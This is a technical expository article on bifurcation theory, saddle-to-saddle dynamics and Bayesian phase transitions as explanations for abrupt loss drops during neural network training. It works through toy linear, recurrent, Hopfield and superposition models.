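# Bifurcation theory and abrupt capability changes in neural network training

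## What a bifurcation is, and when training crosses one

A bifurcation is a change in the number or stability of a system's equilibria when a parameter passes a critical value. The idea belongs to dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of systems that change over time by a fixed rule. For example, a plastic ruler stood on end stays straight under a light load and buckles to one side at a definite heavier load. Researchers have applied the idea to artificial neural networks because these networks sometimes barely improve over a long stretch of training and then improve a great deal over a short one. A sudden improvement is not necessarily a bifurcation, however. Deciding whether one has occurred requires care in identifying the system and the parameter that corresponds to the load.

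A neural network turns an input into an output using a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. A loss function measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones. Gradient descent trains the network by repeatedly adjusting the weights in the direction that reduces the loss fastest, and the learning rate sets the size of each step. When the steps are very small, the weights follow a nearly smooth curve. This limit is called gradient flow, and in it each weight w changes at the rate dw/dt = −∂L/∂w, where L is the loss.

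Gradient flow is a rule for how the weights change, and the quantities that change under such a rule are called its state. An equilibrium is a state that the rule leaves unchanged. It is stable if small disturbances die out and unstable if they grow. A control parameter is a quantity that stays fixed, or changes only slowly, while the state evolves. For the ruler, the sideways bend is the state and the load is the control parameter.

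### The saddle-node bifurcation and slow passage

The equation dx/dt = r + x², with state x and control parameter r, shows the simplest way for an equilibrium to disappear. Equilibria require x² = −r, so for negative r there are two, at −√(−r) and +√(−r). The lower one is stable because x decreases towards it from between the two equilibria, where dx/dt is negative, and increases towards it from below, where dx/dt is positive. The upper one is unstable because a state slightly above it moves off towards infinity. As r rises to 0, the two equilibria move together and meet at x = 0. For positive r there are no equilibria, because r + x² is always positive. This is called a saddle-node bifurcation, or fold.

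After the equilibria disappear, a slow region remains near x = 0, which dynamicists call a ghost. For small positive r, the speed at x = 0 is only r, so a state that starts there barely moves at first. Integrating the equation from x = 0 gives t = (1/√r) arctan(x/√r). Since the arctangent approaches π/2 as x grows, escape to infinity takes π/(2√r), which is 15.7 time units at r = 0.01 and 157 at r = 0.0001. In the slower case, about 94 percent of that time passes before x reaches 0.1. Anyone watching during that time would think the system had settled, although it has no equilibrium.

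### The pitchfork, in an equation and in a network

The pitchfork bifurcation arises in systems with a mirror symmetry. The standard equation for its supercritical version, the only one that matters here, is dx/dt = rx − x³, which keeps its form when −x replaces x. For negative r, the only equilibrium is x = 0, and it is stable. For positive r, x = 0 is unstable, and two stable equilibria branch off at +√r and −√r. A small disturbance determines which branch the state takes.

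A very small network has a pitchfork in its training. Let it multiply its input by one weight and then by another, so that the output is w₁w₂ times the input, and let the task be to multiply by a positive target s. The loss is (w₁w₂ − s)² plus a penalty μ(w₁² + w₂²). The penalty, called weight decay, is a standard device for keeping weights small. *On regularization of gradient descent, layer imbalance and flat minima* (2020) gives the gradient flow for such chains of weights with the target set to 1. For a general target, with both weights equal to w and a factor of 2 absorbed into the unit of time, the flow is

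dw/dt = w(s − μ − w²).

The weights can be treated as equal with little loss of generality, because weight decay makes the imbalance between neighbouring layers shrink exponentially. *Cascading Through the Hierarchy* (Ladewig, Ersoy and Wiesner, 2026) shows this for linear networks of any width and depth.

The equation is the pitchfork with r = s − μ. If μ exceeds s, the only equilibrium is w = 0, where the network outputs zero for every input, and every starting point leads there. Once μ drops below s, that equilibrium becomes unstable and the weights settle at √(s − μ) or −√(s − μ). Either way, the network multiplies its input by s − μ, which is the correct multiplier s minus the decay μ. Ziyin and Ueda (2022), in *Exact Phase Transitions in Deep Learning*, proved the general version for linear networks with one hidden layer: the transition comes exactly where the weight decay equals the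 strength of the correlation between input and output. Networks with several inputs and outputs can have several such correlations, and Ladewig and colleagues find a separate threshold for each, at least when the input and output statistics line up suitably. In their example, the correlations have strengths of 0.95, 0.55 and 0.3, and the network learns the features one at a time as the decay is gradually lowered past those values.

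Close to the threshold, recovery from disturbances is slow. Suppose μ is slightly larger than s and a disturbance moves w away from zero. While w is small, the equation is nearly dw/dt = −(μ − s)w, so the disturbance shrinks by a factor of e every 1/(μ − s) time units. That is 10 units when the gap is 0.1 and 1,000 when it is 0.001. At μ = s, only dw/dt = −w³ is left, and the disturbance decays like 1/√t, more slowly than any exponential. Ladewig and colleagues derive the same law for the feature at its threshold in a larger network. Physicists call this slow recovery critical slowing down, and it is the basis of attempts to detect tipping points in advance. Unlike in the ghost's slow passage, the equilibrium still exists and the state is returning to it.

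A third layer changes the kind of bifurcation. With three equal weights the flow becomes dw/dt = w(sw − w⁴ − μ), and w = 0 is now stable for every positive μ. Any positive equilibrium must satisfy sw − w⁴ = μ. The left side rises to a maximum and then falls, so for small μ there are two solutions, the larger stable and the smaller unstable. As μ increases, they meet and vanish in a saddle-node bifurcation, at μ ≈ 0.47 for s = 1. Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, work out this bifurcation for linear networks of three or more layers. The learned solution in these networks is still of substantial size when it disappears, whereas in the two-layer network it shrinks smoothly to zero as the decay increases.

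### What is the state, and what is the parameter?

In all of these examples someone changes μ, which does not happen in an ordinary training run. One can therefore test any claimed transition by identifying the state and the parameter and checking which of them changed. If the data, the loss function and all the settings stay fixed, the weights are the state, no parameter changes, and every equilibrium stays where it was when training began. The loss can still drop suddenly. For example, in the two-layer network with no weight decay, s = 1 and a start at w = 0.001, the product of the weights takes 5.8 time units to reach a tenth of its target and only another 2.2 to reach nine tenths. The delay comes from an unstable equilibrium near the start, which is a saddle of the loss function and does not change during training.

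An experiment by Ersoy and Wiesner shows how easily a bifurcation and a noise-driven jump can be confused. They trained a three-layer linear network on data with two learnable features, at a weight decay of 0.32, where a solution with one feature and a solution with both are each stable. From random weights, the network found the full solution in about 10 epochs, or passes through the data. When they started it in the one-feature solution, it stayed there for about 5,500 epochs and then abruptly learned the other feature, although the weight decay had not changed. Training on small random batches adds noise to the weight updates, which eventually carried the weights over the barrier between the two solutions. In further runs, the logarithm of the escape time grew almost linearly with the ratio of batch size to learning rate, as expected for noise-driven escape. The saddle-node bifurcation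 therefore explains why there are two stable solutions at that setting, but the sudden change came from noise. Because Ersoy and Wiesner deliberately started the network in the one-feature solution, the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training gets stuck this way.

A training run can cross a real bifurcation in two ways. An outside setting may change during training, as when someone lowers the weight decay on a schedule. Or the weights, which are the state in training, may act as parameters for a faster process. Recurrent networks are the obvious candidate because they feed their activity back into themselves, so the activity evolves by its own rule while the weights hardly change. The Transmitter's *The missing half of the neurodynamical systems theory* describes a biological counterpart. In models of a cortical circuit, activity that outlasts its stimulus appears suddenly once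 the recurrent connections pass a threshold strength. The activity is the state and the connection strength is the parameter, so learning that strengthened the connections past the threshold would cross a bifurcation of the activity.

This line of work goes back to 1992, when Kenji Doya pointed out that even a network with a single recurrent unit can pass through a saddle-node bifurcation during training, with a jump in the loss. In *Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training* (2023), Eisenmann, Monfared and colleagues proved for a class of recurrent networks that certain bifurcations drive the gradient of the loss to infinity and others drive it to zero.

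### New attractors in a learning Hopfield network

*Memorisation and forgetting in a learning Hopfield neural network* (Essex, Janson and colleagues, 2025) follows the bifurcations of one recurrent network through its whole training. A Hopfield network stores memories as attractors, stable patterns of activity that it settles into when it starts from a similar pattern. This one had 81 neurons and 3,240 distinct weights, which all started close to zero. It learned by a Hebbian rule, which strengthens the connection between two neurons when their activities agree. Training looped through six random patterns, presenting each for 12 time units, until t = 6,000.

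The group first had to settle a problem of definition. The full learning network is a single system whose state includes both the activities and the weights. Its parameters, such as input strength and learning rate, never change, so by the textbook definition it has no bifurcations. Treating the weights as parameters instead does not help much. The standard procedure is to vary one parameter and examine the equilibria at each fixed value, but in this network thousands of weights change at once, and they keep changing along with the activity.

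To get around this, they freeze the weights at training time t, switch off the input, and let the activity evolve over a separate time variable. Given the initial conditions and the sequence of inputs, t determines all the weights, so it can serve as the single control parameter. The state is the activity of the frozen network. In the model's equations, the weights respond about 300 times more slowly than the neurons, so it is natural to separate the two timescales.

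Until t = 6.5, the frozen network has a single attractor, with every neuron at zero, and no memories. At t = 6.5, a pitchfork bifurcation destabilises that attractor and creates two new ones. A pair of saddle-nodes at t ≈ 22.9 adds two more, and two more pairs at t ≈ 35.9 add another four. The saddle-nodes come in pairs because the equations keep their form when every neuron changes sign. Saddle-nodes also destroy attractors. At t ≈ 509, while the same six patterns are still cycling, two attractors merge with unstable fixed points and vanish. At t ≈ 6,065, shortly after the network switches to a new set of patterns, another pair of saddle-nodes destroys a memory from the old set.

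Essex and colleagues conclude that forgetting happens when the weights cross back over a boundary that they crossed earlier to create the memory. In a network of three neurons, with only three distinct weights, they could draw the entire boundary and see the weights cross it at t ≈ 48, cross back at t ≈ 52 and cross again at t ≈ 79. For 81 neurons, they tracked the births and deaths of the attractors directly but computed only a slice of one boundary at one moment, so the recrossing there is a plausible inference. A new attractor is not always a useful memory, since some corresponded to no training pattern and some to several at once. Because the Hebbian rule does not work by descending a loss, this network has no sudden drop in loss to explain.

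### The ghost mechanism

Dinc, Cirakman and colleagues (2025), in *Ghost mechanism*, do set out to explain sudden drops in loss, in recurrent networks that learn to delay a response. In their simplest task, delayed activation, the output must be 0 until time T and 1 from T until 2T. They begin with a model that has one activity variable, κ, which starts at zero and obeys the saddle-node equation from above, dκ/dt = r + κ². The output switches from 0 to 1 when κ passes a high threshold. κ is the state, and r, which stands in for the weights, is the parameter that training adjusts.

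For positive r, the activity takes time π/(2√r) to get past the ghost. The output is right when this time equals T, which gives r* = π²/(4T²), so doubling the delay requires dividing r by four. If the loss is the total time the output is wrong, it equals T − π/(2√r) when r is above r*, because the switch comes too early. When r is between r*/4 and r*, the switch comes late and the loss is π/(2√r) − T. Below r*/4, the output never switches within the trial, so the loss is T for every such r. The gradient is then zero, and gradient descent stops. Dinc and colleagues call this region the no-learning zone.

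The sudden improvement comes from the shape of this loss. Above r* its slope is π/(4r^(3/2)), which is gentle for large r and steep near r*, so r changes slowly at first and then faster. If r starts at 10r*, the formulas imply that the loss is still T/2 after nine tenths of the training time. In the group's own run, with T = 100, the loss fell abruptly around epoch 1,500. r stayed positive throughout, so the activity had no equilibria before or after the drop. Training therefore produced a ghost, the remnant of a saddle-node, without crossing the bifurcation.

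The same steepness makes it hard for training to stay at the solution. At a smooth minimum the slope fades to zero, but here it is 2T³/π² on either side of r*, so each step overshoots. If one step covers the distance 3r*/4 from the optimum to the no-learning zone, training stops. Setting the step size equal to this distance gives a critical learning rate of 3π⁴/(32T⁵), about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ for T = 100, and the simulations failed at that rate and above. If the loss is an average over time instead of a total, the critical rate falls as 1/T⁴, so long delays still require very small steps. An overshoot large enough to make r negative does cross the saddle-node bifurcation, and learning then fails because the activity comes to rest at the new stable equilibrium and the output stays at 0.

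Turning to larger networks, Dinc and colleagues first trained networks of 100 neurons whose recurrent weight matrix had rank one, so a single variable could summarise their activity. At a moderate learning rate, the loss dropped abruptly as a ghost formed. After every epoch, the summary variable had exactly one equilibrium in the range they searched, so again there was no bifurcation. At a higher rate, a saddle-node bifurcation occurred, the gradient fell almost to zero and the network never recovered. In a batch of 100 such networks, 48 ended up in the no-learning zone. Making their outputs less sharply 0 or 1 restored a usable gradient and allowed them to learn the task again, which is good evidence that overconfident wrong answers had kept them there.

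Harder tasks can combine these mechanisms in a single training run. In one task, the network sees one of two cues and must report which it was after a delay. A rank-two network learned this with two sharp drops in loss. During the first drop, the activity went through a bifurcation and acquired two attractors, one for each answer, but the answers came too early. The formation of two ghosts, one for each cue, accounts for the second drop, because the ghosts delayed the answers.

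In the examples the group examined, networks with no restriction on rank also developed ghosts, alongside ordinary equilibria and, in one task, a slow region that was unstable in some directions. They could also delay a response in other ways, such as by sending the activity along a curved path. On the delayed-activation task, they tolerated learning rates nearly a hundred times higher than the rank-one networks, but they still had a critical rate and could get stuck above it. The exponents in the formula for that rate come from the one-variable model.

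## Saddle-to-saddle dynamics: sudden learning on a fixed loss

In the two-layer network without weight decay, learning was sudden although no equilibrium changed. The loss drops only after a delay because the weight w starts near zero and grows exponentially, like eᵗ for a target of 1 while w is small. After 4.6 time units, w has grown a hundredfold, from 0.001 to 0.1, but the loss, (1 − w²)², has fallen by only 2 percent. Starting ten times closer to zero delays the drop by another 2.3 time units but barely changes the drop itself.

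The point where both weights are zero is a saddle because the gradient there is zero, and the loss falls if the two weights grow with the same sign but rises if they grow with opposite signs. Training can therefore leave this point without noise, whereas in Ersoy and Wiesner's experiment it needed noise to leave the stable one-feature solution.

In larger networks, the descent from one saddle can end near another, where the loss plateaus again. Researchers call this saddle-to-saddle dynamics. It gives the loss curve a staircase shape even though the loss function is fixed.

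### Deep linear networks: one step proved, the rest conjectured

Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*, studied networks that multiply their input by L matrices in turn. Such a network can only compute a single matrix, the product of its layers, but its training is nonlinear because the loss depends on that product. The initial weights are random with variance n^(−γ), where n is the width, the number of neurons in each hidden layer. As n grows, the exponent γ determines what lies near the starting point:

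- For γ from 1 − 1/L up to 1, the distance to the nearest global minimum shrinks like n^(−(1−γ)(L−1)/2), while the distance to the nearest saddle grows like n^((1−γ)/2).
- At γ = 1, both distances stay of order 1.
- For γ above 1, the distance to the nearest saddle shrinks like n^(−(γ−1)/2), while the nearest global minimum stays at a distance of order 1.

Jacot and colleagues call the change at γ = 1 a phase transition. At a given width, changing γ moves the starting point but leaves every equilibrium where it was, so the transition is not a bifurcation of the training dynamics. The loss curve does depend on γ. As the width of four-layer networks increased from 10 to 100 to 1,000, the plateaus disappeared when γ was below 1 and grew longer when γ was above 1. At γ = 1, they stayed roughly the same length from width 100 to 1,000.

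The main theorem describes a network of fixed width in the limit where its initial weights shrink towards zero. The network's path away from the origin then becomes that of a network with one neuron per layer, up to a rotation of the hidden layers. It leads to a point where the network's matrix has rank one, so the network responds to a single direction of the input. If the network is wide enough, this point is another saddle unless it already minimises the loss. The theorem assumes that the gradient at the origin has a single strongest direction. Its result holds with probability 1 for networks of up to three layers, but only with probability at least 1/2 for deeper ones, because Jacot and colleagues could not rule out that deeper networks get stuck at the origin or at saddles connected to it.

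They conjecture that training then moves to a saddle of rank two, and so on until the rank is high enough to fit the data. This is hard to prove for two reasons. Random initial weights make the run leave the origin in a typical direction, but training determines how it approaches the next saddle, and it might approach along a direction that doesn't lead to an escape. In networks with more than two layers, the next saddle is also more complicated than the first, since the loss curves upwards in some directions and is very flat in the ones that lead out.

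Their experiments fit the conjecture. They trained a four-layer network of width 100, with γ = 2, to reconstruct a 10 × 10 matrix of rank 3 from some of its entries. The loss went through three plateaus, one at the origin and one at each of two later saddles. Learning in this order can also reduce error on unseen data. In completing a 30 × 30 matrix of rank 1 from a fifth of its entries, the test error approached zero for γ above 1, but for γ below 1 it was no lower than the error from guessing zero everywhere.

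### A case where the whole sequence is known

*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks* (Pesme and Flammarion, 2023) proves the full sequence for a simpler network. This network computes a weighted sum of its inputs, where each coefficient βᵢ is the product uᵢvᵢ of two trainable weights. Every uᵢ starts at √2·α, where α is the initial scale, and every vᵢ starts at 0.

Let g be the pull on one coefficient, the rate at which the loss falls as that coefficient increases. Gradient flow gives du/dt = gv and dv/dt = gu, so u + v grows at rate g while u − v shrinks at rate g. The coefficient is therefore β = α² sinh(2G), where G is the pull accumulated since the start. For tiny α, β is negligible until G gets close to ln(1/α), where β can become positive, or −ln(1/α), where it can become negative. Dividing G by ln(1/α) gives each coefficient a score s between −1 and 1, and dividing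 time by the same factor makes s change at a rate equal to the pull. The coefficient can be positive only at s = 1 and negative only at s = −1, and is otherwise zero.

Pesme and Flammarion illustrate this with two data points and two coefficients, whose correct values are (−0.2, 2). The inputs satisfy XᵀX = ((1, 0.2), (0.2, 0.1)), and the loss is a quarter of the summed squared errors. The run makes these stops:

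| Coefficients | Loss | Pull on each coefficient | Rescaled time of departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.07 | 0.1 and 0.08 | 10 |
| (0.2, 0) | 0.06 | 0 and 0.06 | 13.3 |
| (0, 1.6) | 0.006 | −0.06 and 0 | 46.7 |
| (−0.2, 2) | 0 | 0 and 0 | stays |

At the origin, the first coefficient has the stronger pull, so its score reaches 1 first, at time 10. The coefficient then jumps to 0.2, the best value available while the second is still zero. The correct value is −0.2, and the sign is wrong because the first input partly substitutes for the second. By now the second score is 0.8, and with a pull of 0.06 it needs another 3.3 units of time to reach 1.

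At that point the second coefficient switches on and the first switches off again, which takes the run to (0, 1.6), the best point with neither coefficient negative. The run can't go straight to the solution because the first coefficient can be negative only when its score is −1, and that score is still 1. The score then moves from 1 to −1 at a rate of 0.06, which takes 33.3 units of time. When it reaches −1, the first coefficient switches on again, now with a negative sign.

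Real times are these numbers multiplied by ln(1/α). For α = 10⁻¹⁰ the jumps come at roughly 230, 307 and 1,075.

The long third wait also shows that a saddle's slopes don't determine how long a run stays there. If the first score had been 0 on arrival, the wait would have been half as long. The weights still reflect the run's earlier path because (u + v)(u − v) stays equal to 2α² throughout. When u + v has grown to order 1, u − v has shrunk to order α², so it has further to grow back. For a similar reason, Pesme and Flammarion reject the common belief that a run always leaves a saddle in the direction where the loss curves down most steeply.

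Their theorem needs only a mild condition on the data, which random continuous data satisfy almost surely. Training ends at the solution whose coefficients have the smallest sum of absolute values. But the theorem describes the limit α → 0 and gives no rate at which real runs approach it. In experiments, the match between theory and training got worse after each saddle, and they used α = 10⁻¹²⁰ for their main illustration, which is too small for an ordinary 32-bit floating-point number to represent.

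### Why later solutions are more complex

In the worked example, a coefficient switches off along the way, so the number of active coefficients doesn't always rise. Networks still often learn simple solutions before complex ones. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) explains this by counting the units a solution needs. A unit can be a neuron, a kernel in a convolutional network or an attention head, which transformers use to move information between positions in their input.

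Their explanation starts from a narrow network at an equilibrium. Duplicating one of its neurons and splitting the original's output weight between the two copies gives a wider network that computes the same function and also has zero gradient. The equilibria of narrow networks are therefore also equilibria of wider ones. Under mild conditions, they are saddles in the wider network if the narrow network couldn't fit the data.

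Two neurons with identical weights receive identical gradients, so they remain identical for the rest of training. The weight settings with this property form an invariant manifold, a set that gradient flow never leaves once inside. There, the network behaves as if it had one neuron fewer. Such manifolds contain paths between these saddles, from one with h effective units to one with h + 1.

Random initial weights will not lie exactly on one of these manifolds, so something has to bring them close to one. Zhang and colleagues find two mechanisms that can do this, both by making some weights grow much sooner than others. In two-layer linear networks, the difference in growth comes from the data. Weights grow along each direction of the input-output correlation at a rate equal to that direction's singular value, which measures its strength. If the weights start at size ε, then when the strongest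 direction reaches order 1, the next is only of order ε^(1−s₂/s₁), where s₁ and s₂ are the two singular values. For example, if ε = 0.0001 and s₂ is half of s₁, the next direction is of order 0.01. The weight matrix is then nearly rank one, so the linear network effectively has one unit.

In networks whose units are quadratic in their own weights, differences in the initial weights make the units grow at different times. The equation dv/dt = v² illustrates this. Its solution is v = 1/(1/v₀ − t), where v₀ is the starting value. If one unit starts at 0.010 and another at 0.009, the first reaches 1 at t = 99, when the second is still at about 0.08, so an 11 percent lead has grown to a twelvefold one. Linear attention, a simplified attention layer without the softmax function, belongs to this class of networks.

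The two mechanisms predict different responses to the same change, and the simulations matched these predictions. Extra width made little difference to linear networks but shortened the plateaus of linear attention, because with more heads the largest starting values lie closer together. Making the singular values equal removed every plateau except the first in linear networks, but only shortened the plateaus in linear attention. Zhang and colleagues also started linear networks with large low-rank weights plus a small perturbation, a point close to an invariant manifold but far from any saddle. As they had predicted, the loss fell quickly at first and the plateaus came later.

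Small initial weights don't guarantee saddle-to-saddle dynamics. In a two-layer tanh network, the weights also become nearly rank-one early in training, because tanh is nearly linear around zero. But doubling the input to tanh does not double its output, so rank-one weights don't generally form an invariant manifold. Without such a manifold, nothing keeps the network on a path to the saddle with one effective unit, and Zhang and colleagues think that tanh networks probably lack saddle-to-saddle dynamics in general.

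### How long the first plateau lasts

A tanh network still has to leave the saddle at the origin, and Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, worked out how long this takes. They suppose that the first r layers start at a small scale ε and the others at ordinary size. A chain with one weight per layer shows where the answer comes from. If the small weights all equal w, the gradient of each contains the product of the other r − 1, so early in training

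dw/dt = κΓw^(r−1).

Here κ is the product of the remaining weights and Γ is the strength of the correlation between input and target. Integrating from ε to a fixed threshold gives a waiting time that is roughly constant for r = 1, grows like ln(1/ε) for r = 2, and grows like 1/ε^(r−2) for r of 3 or more. Making ε ten times smaller therefore adds a fixed delay when r = 2, but multiplies the wait by about 10 when r = 3 and by about 100 when r = 4. If every layer starts small, r is the total depth, and this scaling matches the one Jacot and colleagues found for linear networks.

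The same scaling holds for full networks with smooth activations such as tanh. The proof uses the fact that gradient flow in a linear network conserves the difference between the squared sizes of neighbouring layers, which makes the small layers grow in step. This law is only approximate in smooth nonlinear networks, but the error is small near the origin, and Rawal and DeWeese show that it stays small until the escape is over. Total depth affects only the constant factor, so a very deep network with two small layers still has a logarithmic wait.

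They tested the law on images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), computing Γ directly from the training data. For a set of artificial targets, they fitted one constant to a single MNIST condition and used it to predict the escape times in all the other conditions, including those on CIFAR-10. The predictions were close, and they stayed close when the networks were trained by gradient descent in discrete steps, with or without random batches, instead of gradient flow.

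The theory also makes it harder to read a loss curve as a list of features learned. Suppose the target is the sum of several nonlinear features and the network has a single output. Near the saddle, the network is almost linear and responds to the target only through the average of the target times the input, which is a single vector however many features contribute to it. The network therefore starts learning the features together, in fixed proportions, as it leaves the saddle, and a single drop in the loss can contain several of them. The features can also partly cancel. When Rawal and DeWeese rotated two equally strong features so that they opposed each other more, Γ fell and the wait grew in proportion to 1/Γ. With several outputs, the average is a matrix that can have several singular values, so separate stages are possible again.

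The law covers only the first escape and requires Γ to be above zero. Parity, the product of several inputs that are each +1 or −1 at random, fails this condition because it has no correlation with any single input. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (Singh, De Llanza and Buckley, 2026) analyses parity for learners that see the gradient only up to a fixed error. Unless the first layer starts with sufficiently diverse neurons, the gradient can be indistinguishable from zero for more than one possible target, and the learner makes no progress towards any of them. For parities of more than two inputs, the required diversity grows as a power of the total number of inputs. A plateau on such a task may therefore come from a lack of usable signal rather than slow growth away from a saddle.

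### Deeper networks and larger initial weights

Most of these results concern linear or shallow networks that start with very small weights, so it is unclear how much they explain about networks in use. The closest theoretical result for a practical architecture is in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2025), which studies networks whose ReLU activations keep positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. The paper proves that in the fastest direction of escape from the origin, the deeper layers are approximately rank-one. In layer ℓ, the ratio of the largest singular value to the second largest grows at least in proportion to ℓ^(1/4). This guarantee is weak at realistic depths, since even at layer 100, ℓ^(1/4) is only about 3.

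In a six-layer network trained on MNIST, the effect was clearer than the theorem requires. Training passed two saddles. After the first, each layer had one dominant singular value, most clearly in layers four to six, and a second had emerged by the end of training. But the early layers can behave differently. For eight points on a circle with alternating labels, Bantzis and colleagues found a direction with a rank-two first layer that escapes at speed 0.5, compared with 0.414 for the best rank-one direction. They found it more often in wider networks.

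They did not prove that gradient descent finds the fastest direction in general, and their account of what happens after the first escape is conjecture. They suspect that ReLU networks need depth as well as small weights to show clear stages, since the plateaus were more distinct with six layers than with four.

In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, increasing the scale of the random initial weights gradually shortened the plateaus, because training no longer passed as close to the saddles. At intermediate scales, the networks still learned approximately in order of complexity, but the steps in the loss were less distinct. Networks with large random initial weights generally show no stages. A smooth loss curve therefore doesn't rule out learning in order of complexity, and the theory doesn't predict distinct steps in every training run.

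The results on embedded equilibria and invariant manifolds have been proved for deep networks and for attention layers with softmax, so the saddles and the routes between them also exist in transformers. But Zhang and colleagues analysed whether training follows those routes only in two-layer networks, including linear attention. They conjecture that the same two mechanisms operate within each layer of deeper networks, and some simulations agree. They leave open which layers of a transformer would gain units at each stage, and whether whole layers might come into use instead, since skip connections let signals bypass a layer. It is also unknown whether the embedded equilibria are the only ones. Until that is known, a plateau in a transformer's loss is not enough to show that the network is temporarily using the solution of a narrower one.

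## Dynamical and Bayesian phase transitions

Saddle-to-saddle theory describes how the weights change during a single training run. Another line of work, based on statistics and statistical physics, describes which solution is best at a given value of some parameter. It also predicts sudden changes, but these may not appear during training because the best solution can change while the weights stay the same.

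### When the best solution changes

For the three-layer linear network with weight decay μ, equal weights w and a target of 1, the loss is (w³ − 1)² + 3μw². The zero solution has a loss of 1. The other equilibria satisfy μ = w − w⁴, so their loss is 1 + w³ − 2w⁶. This equals 1 when w³ = 1/2, which gives w ≈ 0.794 and μ = w/2 ≈ 0.397. As μ increases past this value, the global minimum switches from the learned solution to the zero solution.

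The learned solution still exists at this point and vanishes only in the saddle-node bifurcation described earlier, at w³ = 1/4 and μ ≈ 0.472. Slowly raising μ on a trained network therefore causes no abrupt change at 0.397, and the weights collapse to zero only at 0.472. Lowering μ again does not bring them back, because the zero solution is stable for every positive μ. At μ = 0.1, for example, the learned solution has a loss of 0.29, but a run that starts with w below 0.1 still ends at zero, where the loss is 1.

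At 0.397, only the ranking of two equilibria changes. No equilibrium appears, disappears or changes stability, so this is not a bifurcation. Ladewig and colleagues derive both thresholds for any number of layers n. Their formulas imply that the second is n/2^(2−2/n) times the first, or 1.19 times for three layers and 2.87 times for ten. A deep network can therefore stay in a learned solution well after that solution has stopped being the best one.

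Ziyin and Ueda define phase transitions only by how the lowest available loss changes with weight decay. They prove that in networks with two or more hidden layers, the slope of this loss jumps, which physicists call a first-order transition. In the example, the slope is 3w² at the learned solution and 0 at the zero solution, so it drops from 1.89 to 0 at μ = 0.397. They had no formula for the critical value in their general case, which includes noise in the hidden units. In their experiments on networks with two hidden layers, initial weights with a standard deviation of 0.3 favoured the learned solution, and those with 0.01 favoured the zero solution. Over a wide range of weight decays, one of the two initializations missed the global minimum.

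The same gap can occur when the parameter is the amount of data. *Weight decay induced phase transitions in multilayer neural networks* analyses a single unit with a small weight decay. A second state with low error appears once the rescaled number of examples reaches about 12, but becomes globally stable only at about 15.

### Free energy and the local learning coefficient

Rankings can also change in Bayesian statistics as data accumulate. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, a probability distribution φ(w) over the network's weights w. After n examples, the updated distribution, called the posterior, is proportional to exp(−nL(w))φ(w), where L(w) is the average negative log-likelihood, a loss that is large when the network gives the observed data a low probability.

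The posterior probability of a region of weights is proportional to the integral of this expression over the region. The region's free energy F is minus the logarithm of that integral, so low free energy means high probability. If one region's free energy is lower by 3, it has about 20 times the probability. For large n, the free energy of a region around a solution is approximately

F ≈ nL + λ log n + c.

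The first term measures fit. Each additional example reduces the probability of a poorly fitting solution by a further factor, so the term's penalty for a given excess loss grows in proportion to n.

The second term measures the volume of weights around the solution that have nearly the same loss. Suppose the loss rises quadratically in d directions. Weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum then lie within about √ε of the solution in each direction, so their volume is proportional to ε^(d/2). With n examples, the posterior mostly covers weights with an excess loss of around 1/n, so the volume shrinks like n^(−d/2). Its negative logarithm is (d/2) log n, so the local learning coefficient λ is d/2. Each quadratic direction therefore adds 1/2 to λ, while a direction in which the loss rises like x⁴ adds only 1/4, and one in which the loss stays constant adds nothing. A solution with a small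 λ is simple in the sense that many nearby settings of the weights work almost equally well.

The last term, c, collects what hardly depends on n, including how probable the prior made these weights in the first place.

In classical statistical models, λ is half the number of parameters at every solution. Neural networks break the assumptions behind that result because many different weights can compute the same function. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory covers such models, in which λ can differ between solutions. Suppose solution B's loss is ΔL lower than solution A's and its λ is Δλ higher. Ignoring constants, their free energies are equal when n/log n = Δλ/ΔL. Because n grows faster than log n, the solution with the lower free energy changes from A to B as the sample size n increases past this point, and this change is called a Bayesian phase transition.

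A Bayesian phase transition is a change in a probability distribution over weights as the control parameter n varies. Both solutions can exist before and after the switch, so the transition resembles the tie at μ = 0.397 rather than the saddle-node at μ = 0.472.

### Pentagons and hexagons

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) tested this theory on a network small enough to analyse almost completely. Elhage and colleagues introduced the model in 2022 to study how networks represent more features than they have dimensions. In the version with six features and two dimensions, each input has one active feature, chosen at random, with a value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the six numbers into two, then approximates the original six as ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

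Each column of W represents one feature as an arrow in the plane. Arrows that point in similar directions interfere, so an active feature also raises the outputs of its neighbours. Negative biases b cancel part of this interference, because ReLU sets negative outputs to zero.

Many of the critical points, where the gradient of the loss is zero, are regular polygons. In the 6-gon, all six arrows have length 1.32 and lie 60 degrees apart. In the 5-gon, five arrows have length 1.17 and the network does not represent the sixth feature. That omission alone contributes 1/18, or 0.056, to the 5-gon's loss.

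| Solution | λ | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5-gon | 7 | 0.06874 |
| 5⁺-gon | 8.5 | 0.06180 |
| 6-gon | 8.5 | 0.04819 |

Here λ is half the number of directions in parameter space in which the loss rises. The network has 18 parameters, twelve in the arrows and six in the biases. Rotating the whole 6-gon leaves the loss unchanged, and the loss rises in the other 17 directions, so λ is 17/2. In the 5-gon, the sixth arrow and its bias can also vary within limits without changing the loss. This removes three more directions, so λ is 14/2. The 5⁺-gon is a 5-gon whose sixth output is fixed at 1/12, the average value of that feature. This lowers the loss slightly, but the sixth arrow and bias can no longer vary freely.

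Between the 5-gon and the 6-gon, ΔL is 0.02055 and Δλ is 1.5. Without constant terms, the switch should come at n ≈ 445. Chen and colleagues predict 601 because they include the prior, a normal distribution that makes large weights less probable. The prior adds half the squared length of the weight vector to the free energy. This term is 6.38 for the 6-gon and at least 3.62 for the 5-gon. The equation becomes 0.02055n = 1.5 ln n + 2.75, which gives n ≈ 601.

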